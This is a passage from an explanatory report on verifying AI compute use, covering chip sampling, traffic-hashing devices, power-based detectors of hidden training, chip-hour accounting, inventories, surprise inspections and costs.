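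Inspectors would need to check few chips to find a very large training run. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ calculations, slightly above California's threshold, would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year. If a company owns 100,000 H100s, a randomly chosen chip has about a 4 percent chance of having been used for the run. By Shavit's calculation, checking about 60 chips a year would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of catching the company, provided the run continues to twice that size. To catch runs the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, inspectors would need to check more than 24,000 chips a year.

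### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Later designs rely less on data the chips report about their own activity, partly because chips' security features have a poor record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by Intel that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. The paper proposes adding separate devices that intercept data travelling between chips or measure the chips' power use, with whistleblowers and staff interviews as further checks.

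Cankaya and colleagues describe one such device, which sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world:

1. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. A passive optical splitter gives the developer a copy of this signal, so that it can confirm that no secrets are leaving.
3. The developer stores the original data.
4. Inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching data in a secure facility.
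5. Computers there repeat the calculations to see whether the declared job really produced that output.

Repeating a calculation exactly has been difficult but is getting easier. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes a leading model's calculations repeatable to the last bit, apparently with little loss of speed.

The device is better at detecting a secretly trained model leaving the building than at detecting secret work done there. A trained model can take up a terabyte, but the result of an unreported test may be a single number.

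These proposals are mostly meant for treaties between rival states, where each side's intelligence services may help it cheat. A regulator checking a company in its own country can use simpler methods, such as daily commitments to an ordinary scheduling log, because it can question the company's staff and fine the company for false statements.

### What researchers have tested

| Method | State in late 2026 |
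|---|---|
| Commitments to log files | Ordinary software can do this now |
| Counting chips on site | An established method in export control |
| Chips that sign records of their own work | Limited versions exist, with doubtful security |
| Re-running pieces of a training run | Small experiments, with no proof against false records |
| Measuring the current of one chip | Works in a test on a single chip |
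| Measuring the power of a whole site | Works in simulations |
| Hashing all traffic in and out | A design built from proven parts, but untested as a whole |
| Random copies of the weights on each chip | A proposal |

Some developers have begun to try the signing methods. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used chips' security features to run confidential safety tests. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic has also promised a prototype that signs a model's answers so others can trace them to a particular set of weights.

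The most concrete test of a sensor comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A detector learned the current pattern of the declared work and raised an alarm when the current deviated from it. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

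One false alarm isn't enough to estimate a rate precisely, but at the observed rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips or react only to long alarms. The detector can also fail with no visible sign if the developer tampers with the recording it learns from. Inspectors can test the detector with their own training runs, though Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every such failure.

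A power meter on a whole site would be cheaper than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm that large training runs produce in a site's power use. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 percent of runs that nobody tried to hide, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Against the best disguise they tried, it caught at least 87 percent over a full day. In small experiments, training with that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing. However, the study had no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm.

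### Runs missing from the log

Inspectors can't sample a run that isn't in the log, just as the FDA can't sample trial sites it has no list of. But they can find out that something is missing if they know how many chip-hours the log should contain. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and inspectors check a month of 720 hours:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 × 720) | 7.20 million |
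| In the log | 6.30 million |
| Explained by downtime | 0.36 million |
| Unaccounted for | 0.54 million |

The missing 0.54 million chip-hours are 7.5 percent of the total. On H100s running at half their maximum speed, they would be enough to train GPT-3 about three times, but only about 1 percent of what a run of 10²⁶ calculations needs. They would also be enough for more than 300 tests of 1,600 chip-hours each. Leaving out one such test would change the total by only 0.02 percent, so adding up chip-hours is a good way to find large missing training runs but can't realistically reveal a missing test.

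Inspectors should also check the downtime. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours, according to figures cited by Cankaya and colleagues. At that rate, the developer in the example would have about 144 failures in the month, and the downtime would average 2,500 chip-hours per failure. This is plausible if all 10,000 chips were working on one job and each failure stopped it for 15 minutes. If each failure stopped only one eight-chip server, the server would have been out of service for an average of 13 days, and inspectors should ask for repair records.

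A log can also add up perfectly and still be false, if the developer overstates how long its declared jobs took. Inspectors can estimate the time a job should have taken from the number of calculations in it:

chip-hours = calculations ÷ (maximum calculations per chip-hour × share of the maximum achieved)

The estimate is sensitive to the last term. A job of 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations takes 4 million chip-hours on H100s running at 50 percent of their maximum speed and 5 million at 40 percent. That difference of 1 million chip-hours is almost twice the gap in the example, so an honest developer with inefficient software could appear to be cheating. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a job declared as 10²⁵ calculations for which the chips do 1.5 × 10²⁵.

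### Where the total could come from

The developer shouldn't be the only source for the 7.2 million chip-hours. Inspectors could get a total from a count of the chips, from cloud providers' bills or from electricity meters. The margins in this table are rough calculations for the example:

| Source | What it measures | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Chip-hours available | About 1 percent after 300 clean random checks, for known sites only |
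| Cloud bills | Chip-hours rented | Probably small for rented hours, but unknown for hours of actual use |
| Electricity | Whether the chips were working | An error of 10 percent would be 0.72 million chip-hours, more than the gap |

#### Chip inventories

If inspectors pick 300 of the 10,000 serial numbers at random and find every chip, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the listed chips are missing. For a compute log, the greater danger is chips that aren't on the list, so inspectors should also pick racks at random and see whether the list includes the chips in them. Neither check covers a site they don't know about, so they also need sales records from the chips' suppliers.

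Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that American export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it has now. They also warn that inspectors can't rely on labels. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China, in a scheme that involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of the missing servers. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on to check that they work.

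The paper also suggests a check that needs no visit. Officials would pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby office, such as an American embassy. That is enough time to take a chip out of a server but probably not to retrieve one from another country, so giving short notice works almost as well as giving none.

#### Cloud bills

Cloud providers usually charge by the chip-hour, so inspectors can compare a developer's log with its bills for rented chips. The provider keeps its own copy of the bills, which the developer can't alter. But a bill may include chips that the developer reserved and left idle, and it won't include chips that the developer owns or rents from other providers. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply as moderately effective and note that export-control officials don't use such audits yet.

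#### Electricity

Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply to count the hours its chips are active. A single meter for the whole site is simpler, but it also measures the power used by cooling and other equipment, which inspectors have to subtract.

Electricity use is a poor measure of how much calculating the chips did in those hours. Baker and colleagues report that a chip may run at less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its maximum speed, depending on the job and the software. They also say that its speed has no simple relationship to its power use. Inspectors could use electricity use to test a claim that thousands of chips were switched off for a week, but probably not to prove that 7.5 percent of the work is missing.

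For a developer that owns its chips, the inventory is the best starting point, because a 1 percent error in it would change the total by only 72,000 chip-hours. Bills and meters can then help explain the gap.

### What surprise adds

Surprise adds little when inspectors check entries that the developer has already committed to, but it can help them find a job that the developer never logged. An inspector who arrives unannounced can see which chips are busy and ask which logged jobs they are running. With a few hours' warning, the developer could stop an unlogged job before the inspector arrives. The check also requires developers to log each job when it starts, because otherwise staff could add the entry after the inspector notices the job.

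Whether a surprise visit would reveal the missing 0.54 million chip-hours depends on how they were used. If 750 chips ran unlogged jobs all month, an inspector who checked 40 random chips would find at least one of them 96 percent of the time. If all 10,000 chips ran one unlogged job for 54 hours, an inspector who came at a random time would have a 7.5 percent chance of arriving during the job. It would take nine such visits in the month to have about a 50 percent chance of catching it, and no regulator is likely to visit a data centre that often. Continuous sensors would be more practical, once they work reliably on whole clusters.

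Staff may also know about unlogged jobs. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. They suggest that developers regularly send relevant employees to an office run by the inspectors, for visits of equal length, so that nobody can tell who reported something.

### Confidentiality, security and cost

A compute log contains valuable secrets, such as how many chips a developer used for an unreleased model. Cryptographic commitments keep each entry hidden until inspectors ask for it, and inspectors need to see only the entries they sample. Re-running a job is more intrusive because it requires the data and weights. The usual proposal is to re-run jobs on computers that have no outside connection and report only whether the result matched.

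*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes keeping these computers inside the developer's own facility so that confidential data never leaves it. But the developer would still have to store the original data for as long as inspectors might ask for it. If that data includes customers' conversations, storing it creates a privacy risk.

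New equipment can also give hackers a way in. A sensor clamped around a power cable poses less of a hacking risk than a device that reads network traffic, because it doesn't handle the developer's data. Cankaya proposes reading traffic with simple devices that nobody can reprogram, and using guards and random inspections to prevent tampering.

The monitoring equipment would probably be cheap compared with the chips. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that devices on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's total cost. Devices on the much faster connections inside it would be harder to install. Cankaya aims for a complete system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1 percent would be $3 million.

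The expense of following up false alarms is harder to predict. A mismatch may mean the developer cheated, but a faulty memory chip or a bug in the inspectors' software can also cause one. Developers will stop cooperating if inspectors treat every mismatch as fraud, but accepting every technical excuse would let a dishonest developer explain away any mismatch. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how an investigation proceeds and how much more the developer must disclose at each stage.
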